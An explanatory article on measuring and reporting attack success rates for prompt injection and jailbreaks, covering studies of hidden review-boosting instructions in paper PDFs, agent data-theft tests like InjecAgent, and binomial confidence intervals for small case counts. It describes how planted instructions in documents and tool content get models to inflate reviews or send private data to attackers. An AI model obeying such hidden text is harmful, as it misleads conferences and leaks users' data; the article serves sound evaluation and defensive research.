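# Attack success rates measured on few susceptible cases: instability, uncertainty and reporting

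## What an attack success rate counts, and an example with very few cases

An attack success rate is the percentage of counted cases in which an attack on an AI system succeeds. If a tester sends a chatbot 200 harmful requests, each using some trick, and the chatbot complies with 50, the attack success rate is 25%. Readers use these rates to rank models, attacks and defences.

The systems under attack are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who plants instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page, email or PDF. The model may then follow them as though the user had typed them.

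A case is one item under attack, such as a harmful request, a user task or a paper. An attempt is one run of an attack on a case, and an attacker may make many attempts on the same case. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Judging a jailbreak requires reading the response, because a chatbot can open with "Sure, here's how" and then supply nothing useful. If the attacker only wants a higher score, a rule that compares two numbers is enough. The base of a rate is the set of cases in its denominator, or the number of cases in that set. A rate of 37.5% on a base of eight means three successes.

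Peer review is convenient for studying prompt injection because reviewers already rate papers numerically. Some conference reviewers have a language model write their reviews, and some authors have responded by hiding text in their PDFs that asks the model for praise. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to the 2024 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Ten models reviewed the papers with no injection, with one asking for a positive review, and with one asking for a negative review. Keuper reported the share of all ratings that were "borderline accept" or better.

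For GPT-5-mini, that share rose from 54% to 100% under the flattering instruction. For Mistral-medium-2508, it rose only from 99% to 100%, because the model already accepted nearly every paper and the instruction could change the outcome for only about one paper in a hundred. This one-point gain does not indicate near-immunity. The model followed the hidden text almost without exception, and the hostile instruction lowered its share to 0%.

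Researchers keep only the cases whose clean result (what the system does when no attack is present) leaves room for the attack to succeed visibly. These cases are the susceptible base, and the success rate over them alone is a conditional rate. The unconditional rate divides the successes by all the cases tested. The choice of base can change the reported rate considerably. Li, Davies and Gal (2026) tested a milder manipulation, rewording a paper's abstract to please an AI reviewer. Their strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time among papers that the original AI review had recommended rejecting.

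A low rate can also result from how outcomes are counted. In Keuper's test, DeepSeek-R1 70B's acceptance rate barely changed under either instruction, at 6%, 5% and 5% across the three conditions. But 70% of its ratings were values that do not exist on the ICLR scale, most often a 4, so the steady acceptance rate does not show that the model was robust. Keuper found that the models that seemed to resist were largely the ones that could not fill in the review form properly.

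Restricting the base solves the problem of the reviewer that accepts everything, but it makes the size of the base depend on the system under test. A generous reviewer leaves very few papers in the base.

### Twelve AI reviewers and 898 papers

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models review 898 machine-learning papers, both as submitted and with a hidden instruction added. The papers come from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (2022) and ICLR (2023 and 2025). The models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Qwen, in versions dated between July 2024 and May 2026.

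The team aimed for 300 papers per round and then dropped incomplete records. They did not sample submissions purely at random. For ICLR 2025, they balanced the sample across four decisions (oral, spotlight, poster and reject), so roughly three in four papers had been accepted. A sample tilted toward good papers will tend to get fewer low ratings than a random sample of submissions, which alone makes the susceptible base smaller.

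Li and colleagues attacked each paper by placing one short instruction at the top that ordered a positive review, in a doctored font that shows human readers something harmless. They otherwise kept the paper, the review form and the rating scale the same. In a side experiment on one model, Gemini-3-Flash, they varied the wording, position and repetition of the instruction. They set the temperature to 0 in all runs. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, so in principle the same input gives the same review. They acknowledge that results may still vary slightly between runs because providers update their commercial services.

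They then computed the attack's effect separately for each model, using only the papers that the model had rated below 8 without the attack. Let r_clean(p) be the model's rating of paper p without the attack and r_inj(p) its rating with the attack. The base is then L = {p : r_clean(p) < 8}. Each model has its own L, although all twelve saw the same papers.

They report three measures over this base. "Score up" is the share of L with r_inj(p) > r_clean(p). Any rise counts, so a move from 3 to 5 counts the same as a move from 3 to 10. "Promoted to ≥ 8" is the share of L with r_inj(p) ≥ 8. Every paper in L started below 8, so any promoted paper also rose in score, and the promotion rate can't exceed the score-up rate. "Neg. reduced" is the share of L for which the model listed fewer weaknesses under attack than in its clean review. The review form asks for three to five weaknesses, so a drop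 from five to four counts as a success.

None of these includes falls in the rating. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark of AI peer review with its own injection test, reports the frequency and average size of both rises and falls, which makes it easier to see how much of the change favors the attacker.

Li and colleagues call the papers in L "originally low-scoring", which is a little misleading. Their rating instructions for both ICLR rounds define 6 as "Accept (threshold for acceptance)" and 8 as "Strong Accept". For NeurIPS 2022, a 7 means "Accept". L can therefore include papers that the model rated as acceptable without an attack, and a move from 6 to 8 counts as a promotion. That move is small, because the ICLR scale allows only the values 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a paper that starts at 6 cannot rise without reaching 8. Keuper set the threshold for a favourable outcome at 6, so the two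 studies define success differently, even though both concern hidden instructions in ICLR papers.

### The rates, and the papers behind them

Li and colleagues report their main results as percentages for each model in each conference round. Three of the twelve models are enough to show the range: Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, and the counts are reconstructed because the paper does not report them.

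| Model | Round | Clean rating below 8 (% of papers) | Rating rose under attack (% of those) | Reconstructed count: rose / below 8 | Weight of one paper (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | NeurIPS 2022 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 20 / 20 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | ICLR 2023 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 10 / 10 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | ICLR 2025 | 2.7 | 37.5 | 3 / 8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | NeurIPS 2022 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 81 / 84 | 1.2 |
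| GPT-4o-mini | ICLR 2023 | 69.7 | 91.9 | 192 / 209 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ICLR 2025 | 59.7 | 25.8 | 46 / 178 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | NeurIPS 2022 | 99.7 | 22.1 | 66 / 299 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ICLR 2023 | 99.0 | 8.1 | 24 / 297 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 26 / 298 | 0.3 |

The reconstructed counts are fairly reliable because one paper in a round of 300 is a third of a percentage point, so a share printed to one decimal place usually fits only one whole number. For Llama at NeurIPS 2022, 20 papers give the reported 6.7%, while 19 would give 6.3% and 21 would give 7.0%. The size of each round has to be inferred, because Li and colleagues state only the target of 300 and the total of 898. For GPT-4o-mini at ICLR 2025, they report that 59.7% of papers were below 8 and, in the text, give a score-up rate of 25.84%. A round of 298 papers fits both figures (178 below 8,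 of which 46 rose), but rounds of 299 or 300 do not. That leaves 300 papers for each of the other two rounds.

The counts also agree with the published rates for the three rounds combined. For GPT-4o-mini, they add up to 319 rises among 471 papers, or 67.73%. For Qwen3.5-9B, they add up to 89 among 135, or 65.93%. Some percentages for other models don't correspond to any whole number of papers, but those in the rows above do.

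The two 100% rates for Llama cover thirty papers in total, and the 37.5% rate for ICLR 2025 represents three papers out of eight. That rate would have been 25% if one fewer paper had risen, and 50% if one more had. For GPT-5.4-mini in the same round, one more or one fewer paper would change the rate only from 8.7% to 9.1% or 8.4%.

The bases differ this much because some models rate papers much higher than others. Llama's ratings exceeded the human reviewers' average by 2.43 points at NeurIPS 2022, 1.50 at ICLR 2023 and 1.81 at ICLR 2025, and it rated only 38 papers in the whole sample below 8. GPT-5.4-mini rated papers lower than the human reviewers did in every round and, by the reconstructed counts, gave only four of the 898 papers an 8 or better. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same authors that Li and colleagues cite,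 also found inflated ratings for weak papers, in a sample of over 1,400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. We should therefore expect AI reviewers to produce small susceptible bases. Llama is the extreme case here, but at ICLR 2023 Qwen3.5-9B had only 19 papers below 8, of which 10 rose, and Qwen3-235B had 26, of which 12 rose (these are also reconstructed counts).

Small case counts matter little to the study's finding for GPT-4o-mini. Its attack success rate dropped from 91.9% of 209 papers at ICLR 2023 to 25.8% of 178 papers at ICLR 2025, and a handful of papers could not plausibly account for that change. A technical report from Wharton Generative AI Labs on the same kind of attack also found GPT-4o mini vulnerable to hidden instructions, with injections raising its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Llama's rate fell between the same two rounds, from 100% of ten papers to 37.5%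 of eight, but with so few papers this is only weak evidence of the same pattern.

GPT-5.4-mini's ratings rose 116 times in all, but only slightly, and none was promoted to 8. The model also listed fewer weaknesses for about a third of its papers in each round. Li and colleagues read this kind of result as a softer tone that can appear even when the rating hardly changes. They may be right, but they do not report how often a list of three to five weaknesses gets shorter on a second run with no attack, so it is hard to say how many of the shorter lists the injection caused. For Llama at NeurIPS 2022, every low rating rose, but only four of the 20 reviews listed fewer weaknesses.

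In an appendix, Li and colleagues name Llama-3.3-70B as a model whose very small subset can produce extreme rates, because a shift in only a few papers changes the percentage a lot. They consider such results informative but "less stable than results for models with much larger low-score bases". They are right, and to their credit they base the main-text discussion on other models and do not emphasize Llama's 100%. But the warning is many pages away from the main table, which has no counts or confidence intervals (ranges that indicate how far chance could have moved a rate). The table does give the share of low-scoring papers, but to get from 2.7% to eight papers, a reader has to work out how many papers were in the round and then multiply.

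Whether Llama is more vulnerable than GPT-5.4-mini depends partly on whether we consider only the papers it scored low or all the papers it might review. At NeurIPS 2022, the scores of all 20 of Llama's low-scoring papers rose, but it reviewed 300 papers. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was much lower, at 22.1%, but represents 66 papers whose scores rose.

Even if everyone agreed on the denominator, the attack success rate would still depend on chance. Another eight papers from the same conference might have given one rise, or six, so a reader needs bounds on that variation. Each of these eight was also counted in the denominator because of a single clean rating. If Llama's ratings vary at all between runs, some of the papers may have been included by accident and might have risen without any attack.

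The study's twelve models and 898 papers produce more than 10,000 pairs of reviews, but those pairs cover only 898 papers, and the main results all rest on one hidden instruction. Most readers will want to compare rates, such as Llama's with GPT-5.4-mini's or ICLR 2023's with ICLR 2025's, but each rate comes from a different set of papers. In the comparison between models, each model's own reviews determined which papers its rate covers.

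## Which cases belong in the denominator

Suppose an AI reviewer reads N papers and would rate S of them low without an attack. The attack then raises the ratings of k of those S papers. The conditional rate is k/S, the unconditional rate is k/N, and a simple identity links them:

k/N = (S/N) × (k/S)

The success rate over all papers equals the share of papers that were susceptible times the success rate among susceptible papers. For GPT-4o-mini at ICLR 2023, Li and colleagues report that 69.7% of papers scored below 8 and that the scores of 91.9% of those rose under attack. The product is 64%, or 192 of 300 papers.

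An author who expects a poor review and wonders whether a hidden instruction would rescue the paper needs the conditional rate. The unconditional rate is for a conference chair who wants to know how many ratings would change if every paper carried the instruction. The chair can't copy that rate from a study, because it depends on the share of weak papers in the sample, and Li and colleagues balanced theirs by conference decision. The chair would have to put the conference's own share of low-rated papers into the identity and assume that the instruction changes weak papers' ratings as often as it did in the study. In practice only some authors hide instructions, and if most of their papers are weak, the share of attacked papers whose ratings change will be closer to the conditional rate.

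A paper that starts at 8 can still rise to 10, but Li and colleagues don't count that rise because the paper was never in the base. The product therefore undercounts rises across all papers. It is exact for promotions to 8 or above, since a paper that starts at 8 is already in that range.

### How the ranking reverses

The last column below multiplies the two published percentages in each row.

| Round | Model | Clean rating below 8 (%) | What counts as success | Success among those (%) | Success as a share of all papers (%) |
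|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | Rating rose | 100.0 | 3.3 |
| ICLR 2023 | GPT-4o-mini | 69.7 | Rating rose | 91.9 | 64.0 |
| ICLR 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.3 | Rating rose | 74.5 | 10.7 |
| ICLR 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 91.3 | Rating rose | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| ICLR 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.3 | Promoted to 8 or above | 65.3 | 9.3 |
| ICLR 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 91.3 | Promoted to 8 or above | 7.0 | 6.4 |

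At ICLR 2023, Llama looks slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini by the conditional rate, but GPT-4o-mini looks about nineteen times more vulnerable by the unconditional rate. Both figures are correct. Llama's conditional rate is high because the attack raised the score of every paper that Llama had scored low, and its unconditional rate is low because there were only ten such papers.

The ranking of models can reverse even when the number of susceptible cases isn't tiny. At ICLR 2025, Gemini-2.5-Flash had roughly 43 papers scored below 8, and GPT-5-mini had roughly 272. Gemini's conditional rate was five times higher, but GPT-5-mini had slightly more score rises overall. The difference is only about seven papers, and Gemini has more successes if success means promotion to 8, because about half of GPT-5-mini's rises ended below 8.

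The identity also caps the unconditional rate at the share of susceptible cases. No attack could have pushed Llama's rate above 3.3% at ICLR 2023, because Llama already gave the other 96.7% of papers an 8 or better. This low rate should not reassure a chair, because it comes from giving high marks to nearly every paper, which is a serious fault in a reviewer with or without hidden text.

### Lenient reviewers, staged tests and rare successes

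Keuper puts the bias of AI reviewers toward acceptance at over 95% "in many models", but only two of the ten models accepted more than 95% of papers with no injection: Mistral-medium-2508 (99%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (98%). Flash-Lite also gave scores that don't exist on the ICLR form 56% of the time. Two more models accepted 94%, and another two accepted 89% and 85%. These rates are still very generous, given that only 43% of the human ratings were "borderline accept" or better and that Keuper had told the models ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions.

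When a model accepts almost every paper, the conditional rate, meaning the attack's success rate among papers the model would otherwise reject, is hard to recover from published figures. GPT-5-nano's acceptance rate rose from 94% to 99% under the flattering instruction. If the instruction turned no acceptances into rejections, it reversed about five in every six rejections. But Keuper reports whole percentages, and rounding alone allows any conditional rate from 73% to 92%. For GPT-5-mini, which rejected nearly half the papers, the same rounding creates an uncertainty of only about one percentage point.

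A denominator can also shrink because a test has stages. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as email or banking software. Its 1,054 cases pair 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, planted in content the agent retrieves, such as a product review. In the 544 data-stealing cases, the attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the user's private data and then sends it to the attacker.

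Zhan and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4, one fine-tuned (trained further) for tool use and one that relied on written instructions alone. The fine-tuned version fetched the data the attacker wanted in 10.1% of cases and then sent it every time. The prompted version fetched it in 32.7% of cases and sent it in 97.7% of those. The fine-tuned agent is therefore slightly worse when only the cases where the data was fetched are counted, but across all cases the data reached the attacker less often, in 10.1% of cases against 31.9% for the prompted agent.

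If nearly all its outputs were usable, the fine-tuned GPT-4's 100% sending rate is based on about 55 cases. The equivalent 100% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 is based on about 31. Zhan and colleagues take the high sending rates as a sign that agents pass on stolen data easily and that this step needs better protection. That may not follow, because in all of those cases the agent had already obeyed the attacker once. The sending step might have gone differently in the cases where the agent ignored the attacker.

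A small base therefore means something different in each kind of test. Llama's base was small because it behaved generously, while the fine-tuned agents' base at the sending step was small because they mostly resisted the fetching step.

A large base with few successes is different from a small base. At NeurIPS 2022, GPT-5.4 rated 97.3% of papers below 8, and the attack promoted 0.3% of those (by reconstruction, one paper out of 292). For Llama at ICLR 2025, it promoted three out of eight. As shares of all papers, these results look similar, at 0.3% and 1.0%. But one promotion in 292 papers is good evidence that GPT-5.4 resists this particular instruction, while eight papers show little either way about Llama.

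### Denominators in other benchmarks

The same choice came up in earlier research on text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. An attacker changes a few words of a text to make the classifier mislabel it, which is pointless if the classifier already mislabeled the original.

Papers define *attack success rate* differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines it as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, measured on 1,000 test samples, which is an unconditional rate. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) defines it as successful attacks divided by total attacks, but this definition doesn't specify whether an input the classifier already got wrong counts as an attack.

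The two definitions can give very different rates. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) report in *TextAttack*, a software toolkit for running such attacks, that one classifier's accuracy fell from 77.30% to 2.23%. The success rate is 75.1% by the *TextDecepter* definition, but 97.1% over only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Morris and colleagues also list several success rates of exactly 100%, which can't be drops in accuracy unless the classifier started at 100% accuracy.

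A defence can look better under the accuracy-drop definition simply by making the classifier less accurate before the attack. Morris and colleagues trained two classifiers to withstand attacks, then ran the HotFlip attack on both. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points for the first (from 73.2% to 66.9%) and by 6.1 points for the second (from 61.9% to 55.8%). The second had the smaller drop, but it also had fewer correct answers to lose. It lost 9.9% of the answers it originally got right, while the first lost 8.6%. These differences are too small to matter much.

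In agent benchmarks, an agent can also fail to produce a usable output, so Zhan and colleagues define two rates. ASR-all divides successes by all outputs. ASR-valid divides them by valid outputs only, excluding those that break the required format, repeat the user's original tool call or have no real content. ASR-all therefore equals ASR-valid times the share of outputs that are valid. In their main results, they use ASR-valid for agents with more than 50% valid outputs, because they consider an invalid output a sign of incompetence rather than resistance to the attack.

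That argument is reasonable, and Keuper's results support it. Keuper kept invalid ratings in the denominator, and the models that produced most of them looked robust. But dropping invalid outputs differs in an important way from dropping papers that already had a high rating. The attack can't affect a clean rating, which exists before the attack, but it can affect whether an output is valid. If an injection confuses an agent into producing garbage, dropping those cases lets the attack change the denominator.

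Excluding cases can also mean that the success rates for each stage no longer multiply to the total. For the small model Qwen-1.8B, Zhan and colleagues report 35.1% for fetching the data and 82.6% for sending it, which multiply to 29.0%, but they report a total of 17.6%. Most likely, many outputs became invalid at the sending step and were dropped from that step's denominator. Whatever the cause, the three percentages can't all be based on a consistent set of cases.

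Sometimes a tester can repair a case instead of dropping it. About 30% of the attacker instructions that Zhan and colleagues first generated lacked a detail the tool needed, such as which currency to sell Bitcoin for. An agent that tried to obey would have stopped to ask, and the attack would have counted as a failure. Zhan and colleagues filled in the missing details by hand, which kept those cases in the denominator.

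Two other agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, set their denominators by attacker goals. AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacker goals, for 949 pairs according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to resist injections. *CommandSans* (2025), another defence paper, describes the AgentDojo success rate as whether the attacker achieves a specific goal. *Meta-SecAlign* explains that WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, has two rates. The intermediate rate counts cases where the attacker's task diverts the agent at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts only those where the agent finishes that task. Dividing the end-to-end rate by the intermediate rate gives a conditional rate much like *InjecAgent*'s for the sending step. This rate would be low for an agent that is easily diverted but not capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

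### The argument for leaving cases out

The argument for a conditional rate has four steps:

1. An attack succeeds on a case when it changes the result in the attacker's favour.
2. If the clean result is already as good as the attacker could want, no such change is possible.
3. That case will therefore count as a failure whether the system obeys the attacker or not.
4. Including such cases lowers the rate by an amount that reflects how generous the system is, and says nothing about how obedient it is.

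If the aim is to measure obedience, those cases should go. The logic is sound, but steps 1 and 2 don't always hold.

Li and colleagues count any rise in score as a success but exclude papers that scored 8, some of which could have risen because 8 isn't the top of the ICLR scale. A paper already at the maximum can still show whether a model obeys a different instruction. Keuper's hostile injection cut Mistral-medium's acceptance rate from 99% to 0%, so the accepted papers were ideal for testing it, although they couldn't test a flattering one. Results from one test can't stand in for the other. For Ministral-8B, the flattering instruction raised acceptance from 89% to 90%, a net gain of about one in eleven of the rejected papers, while the hostile one cut it to 42%, a loss of more than half of the accepted papers.

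Many jailbreak tests count any compliance as a success, whether or not the jailbreak caused it. Requests that the model would have complied with anyway therefore inflate the success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a jailbreak study with 160 supposedly harmful requests. With no jailbreak, the reported success rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B. A jailbreak that did nothing would therefore score about 52% on Vicuna with one attempt per request. If a jailbreak scored 76%, and Vicuna still complied with every request it had complied with before, the jailbreak would have worked on half of the requests that Vicuna had refused.

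Chouldechova and colleagues trace the high starting rates partly to the requests themselves. One harmless request asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that complying with the ten requests in the "political activities" category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Harmless requests like those two don't belong in either denominator.

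### When each model picks its own base

The main objection to conditional rates is that each model's own ratings determine which cases count toward its rate. Llama's 100% at ICLR 2023 is based on the ten papers that Llama rated low, while GPT-4o-mini's 91.9% is based on 209 that GPT-4o-mini rated low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pool has 20 terrible papers, 180 mediocre ones and 100 good ones. Two models each obey a hidden instruction in 50% of the terrible papers and 90% of the mediocre ones. One model rates only the terrible papers low, so its conditional rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The other is stricter and also rates the mediocre papers low, so its rate is 172 out of 200, or 86%. The rates differ by 36 points only because the two denominators include different papers.

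Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. To define that quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what population of attack goals the cases represent, and what conditions the attack takes place under. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying quantities (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

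Their analogy for a failure of coherence is a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison. They found the same problem in a jailbreak paper that compared success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, where the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one.

They also warn against comparing success rates across types of harm, such as crime and adult content, because one set of requests may simply be easier than the other. That warning carries over to AI reviewers. If D is the population of papers, the conditional rate for model M estimates

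α_M = P(r_inj(p) > r_clean(p) | r_clean(p) < 8), for papers p drawn from D.

Because r_clean is M's own rating, the cases included in this average depend partly on M. The averages for Llama and GPT-4o-mini therefore cover different sets of cases, even though both start from the same D.

The comparison can be meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparing different types of harm if each set of requests reflects what real users ask and the conclusion is about typical use, not absolute vulnerability. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to ask whether authors whose papers Llama would mark down gain more from cheating than those whose papers GPT-4o-mini would mark down. Conditional rates address that question if the pool of papers is realistic and large enough.

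We can conclude that Llama is the more obedient model only if we assume that the ten papers it rated low are as easy to promote as the 209 that GPT-4o-mini rated low. Li and colleagues don't report how many papers are in both sets. They have released the models' outputs, so anyone could compare the models on the papers that both rated low, but at ICLR 2023 there are at most ten of those.

Unconditional rates avoid this objection because every model has the same papers in its denominator. They give a coherent comparison of how many ratings the attack would change. They are a poor measure of obedience, however, because a model can get a low rate either by resisting the attack or by already praising every paper without it.

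## Chance variation and confidence intervals for a handful of cases

Llama-3.3-70B's conditional rate at ICLR 2025 (three of eight) and its unconditional rate (three of 298) depend on the same three papers, so the unconditional rate is no better as evidence. A fourth success would increase either rate by a third, which is 12.5 percentage points for the conditional rate and about 0.3 for the unconditional rate.

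To judge how easily a fourth paper could have risen, statisticians treat each case as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose papers of this kind rise with probability p (the true rate), and suppose the cases are independent, so that one paper's result gives no information about the next. The number of successes k among n cases then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

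Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. If the true rate is 50% and there are eight cases, the most likely result is four successes, but that happens only 27% of the time. Three or fewer successes happen 36% of the time. Llama's three successes in eight cases are therefore quite compatible with a true rate of 50%.

The standard error measures the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. To derive it, score each case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent cases add up, so the count k has variance np(1 − p). The rate is k divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The rate therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

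SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Cases (n) | Weight of one case (points) | Standard error if p = 50% (points) | Standard error if p = 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Because of the square root, a tester needs four times as many cases to halve the standard error. The formula also requires p, which the tester doesn't know. The usual interval methods differ mainly in how they handle this unknown.

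### Four intervals for three papers out of eight

The textbook method is the Wald interval, also called the normal-approximation interval. It puts the observed rate p̂ = k/n into the formula in place of p:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so p̂ should be that close to p in about 95% of studies. For three of eight, the estimated standard error is 17.1 points and the interval runs from 4.0% to 71.0%.

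The Wald interval takes two shortcuts. It assumes many cases, although there are only eight here, and it calculates the standard error from the observed rate p̂ instead of the true rate p. The second shortcut makes the lower end of the interval misleading. The interval includes 4% as a plausible true rate, but if the true rate were 4%, only about three studies in a thousand would see three or more successes in eight. The Wald interval ignores the fact that results vary much less when the true rate is that low.

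The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, keeps the bell curve but fixes the second shortcut. It takes each candidate value of p in turn, works out the standard error at that value, and keeps the candidate if p̂ is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The endpoints solve the quadratic equation (p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

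For three of eight, this gives 13.7% to 69.4%. We can check the lower end by hand. At a true rate of 13.7%, the standard error is 12.2 points, and 1.96 times that is 23.8 points, which is the gap between 13.7% and the observed rate of 37.5%.

The middle of the Wilson interval is 41.6%, somewhat closer to 50% than the observed 37.5%, much as if two successes and two failures had been added to the data. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, describe a shortcut by Agresti and Coull that adds these four cases and then applies the Wald formula. Three of eight becomes five of twelve, and the interval is 13.8% to 69.6%. Readers can do this for a published rate with a pocket calculator.

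The Clopper–Pearson interval drops the bell curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true rate at which k or fewer would:

- Lower limit: the p for which P(k or more successes) = 0.025
- Upper limit: the p for which P(k or fewer successes) = 0.025

For three successes in eight cases, the 95% confidence limits are 8.5% and 75.5%. Statisticians call the method used to calculate them "exact" because it involves no approximation, and its coverage never falls below 95%.

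The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed about p before seeing any results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the data gives a curve proportional to p³(1 − p)⁵, which is the Beta(4, 6) distribution. In general, k successes in n cases give Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval of 13.7% to 70.1%.

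| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 8 | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 4.0% to 71.0% | 67 |
| Wilson | 13.7% to 69.4% | 56 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.5% to 75.5% | 67 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 13.7% to 70.1% | 56 |

Given the prior, the Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The other three are confidence intervals, for which the 95% refers to how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over many studies. People often misread them as Bayesian intervals.

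The obvious objection to the Bayesian method is that somebody has to choose the prior. The choice matters little among vague priors. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives 11.9% to 70.5% in the tables that Brown and colleagues print. A more informative prior could matter a lot. A tester who had watched all thirty of Llama's low-rated papers rise in the two earlier rounds might have chosen a prior concentrated near 100%, which would make the interval for ICLR 2025 much higher. That prior would be a mistake if something about the newer papers or their review form had weakened the attack. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language model tests, use uniform priors throughout for roughly this reason. They accept that an informative prior can tighten an interval, but point out that the information behind it is often unavailable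 or unreliable.

For Llama's eight papers, all four methods give intervals that include true rates below one in six and above two in three. That width matters more than the choice of method. The methods agree more closely when there are more cases. For GPT-4o-mini, 46 rises among 178 papers at ICLR 2025 give an interval of 19.4% to 32.3% by Wald and 20.0% to 32.7% by Wilson.

Three of eight is also a favorable example for the Wald interval, which makes sense for only three of the nine possible results with eight cases (three, four or five successes). With one, two, six or seven successes, one end of the interval falls below 0% or above 100%. With none or eight, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. For Llama's ten of ten at ICLR 2023, the Wald interval is likewise a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

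The Wald interval can extend below zero even with a large denominator if successes are rare. For Llama's unconditional success rate of 3 in 298, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which a method's interval contains the true rate. A 95% method should have coverage of about 95%. We can check this by choosing a true rate and calculating the coverage, but not by testing a real attack, because its true rate is unknown.

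Take eight cases and a true rate of 90%. All eight succeed in 43% of studies, and each time the Wald interval is a single point at 100%, which misses. It also misses when four or fewer succeed, though that is rare. In total, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 56% of the time. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | Coverage with 8 cases, true rate 50% | Coverage with 8 cases, true rate 90% |
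|---|---|---|
| Wald | 93.0% | 56.5% |
| Wilson | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 93.0% | 96.2% |

None of these methods produces intervals that contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time. Eight cases have only nine possible results, so each method can produce only nine intervals, and coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses an endpoint of one of them.

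Brown and colleagues showed that these jumps make the Wald interval unreliable at sample sizes most people would consider safe. With a true rate of 50%, its coverage is 95.1% for 17 cases but 91.9% for 40. With a true rate of 20%, it is 94.6% for 30 cases and 92.8% for 98. With 100 cases, coverage drops from 95.2% to 91.1% when the true rate rises from 10.6% to 10.7%.

Their most extreme example concerns rare events, which matter for systems that resist most attacks. With a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases and then drops to 79.2% at 592, so adding one case to a fairly large study would make the interval much less reliable.

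Textbooks usually tell readers to avoid the Wald interval when the sample is small, often requiring at least five or ten expected successes and as many expected failures. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from eleven popular texts and found them inadequate. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50%, the expected counts are 20 successes and 20 failures, which easily satisfy these rules, but the Wald interval's coverage is still the 91.9% above. For 40 cases or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the tester must guarantee at least 95% coverage.

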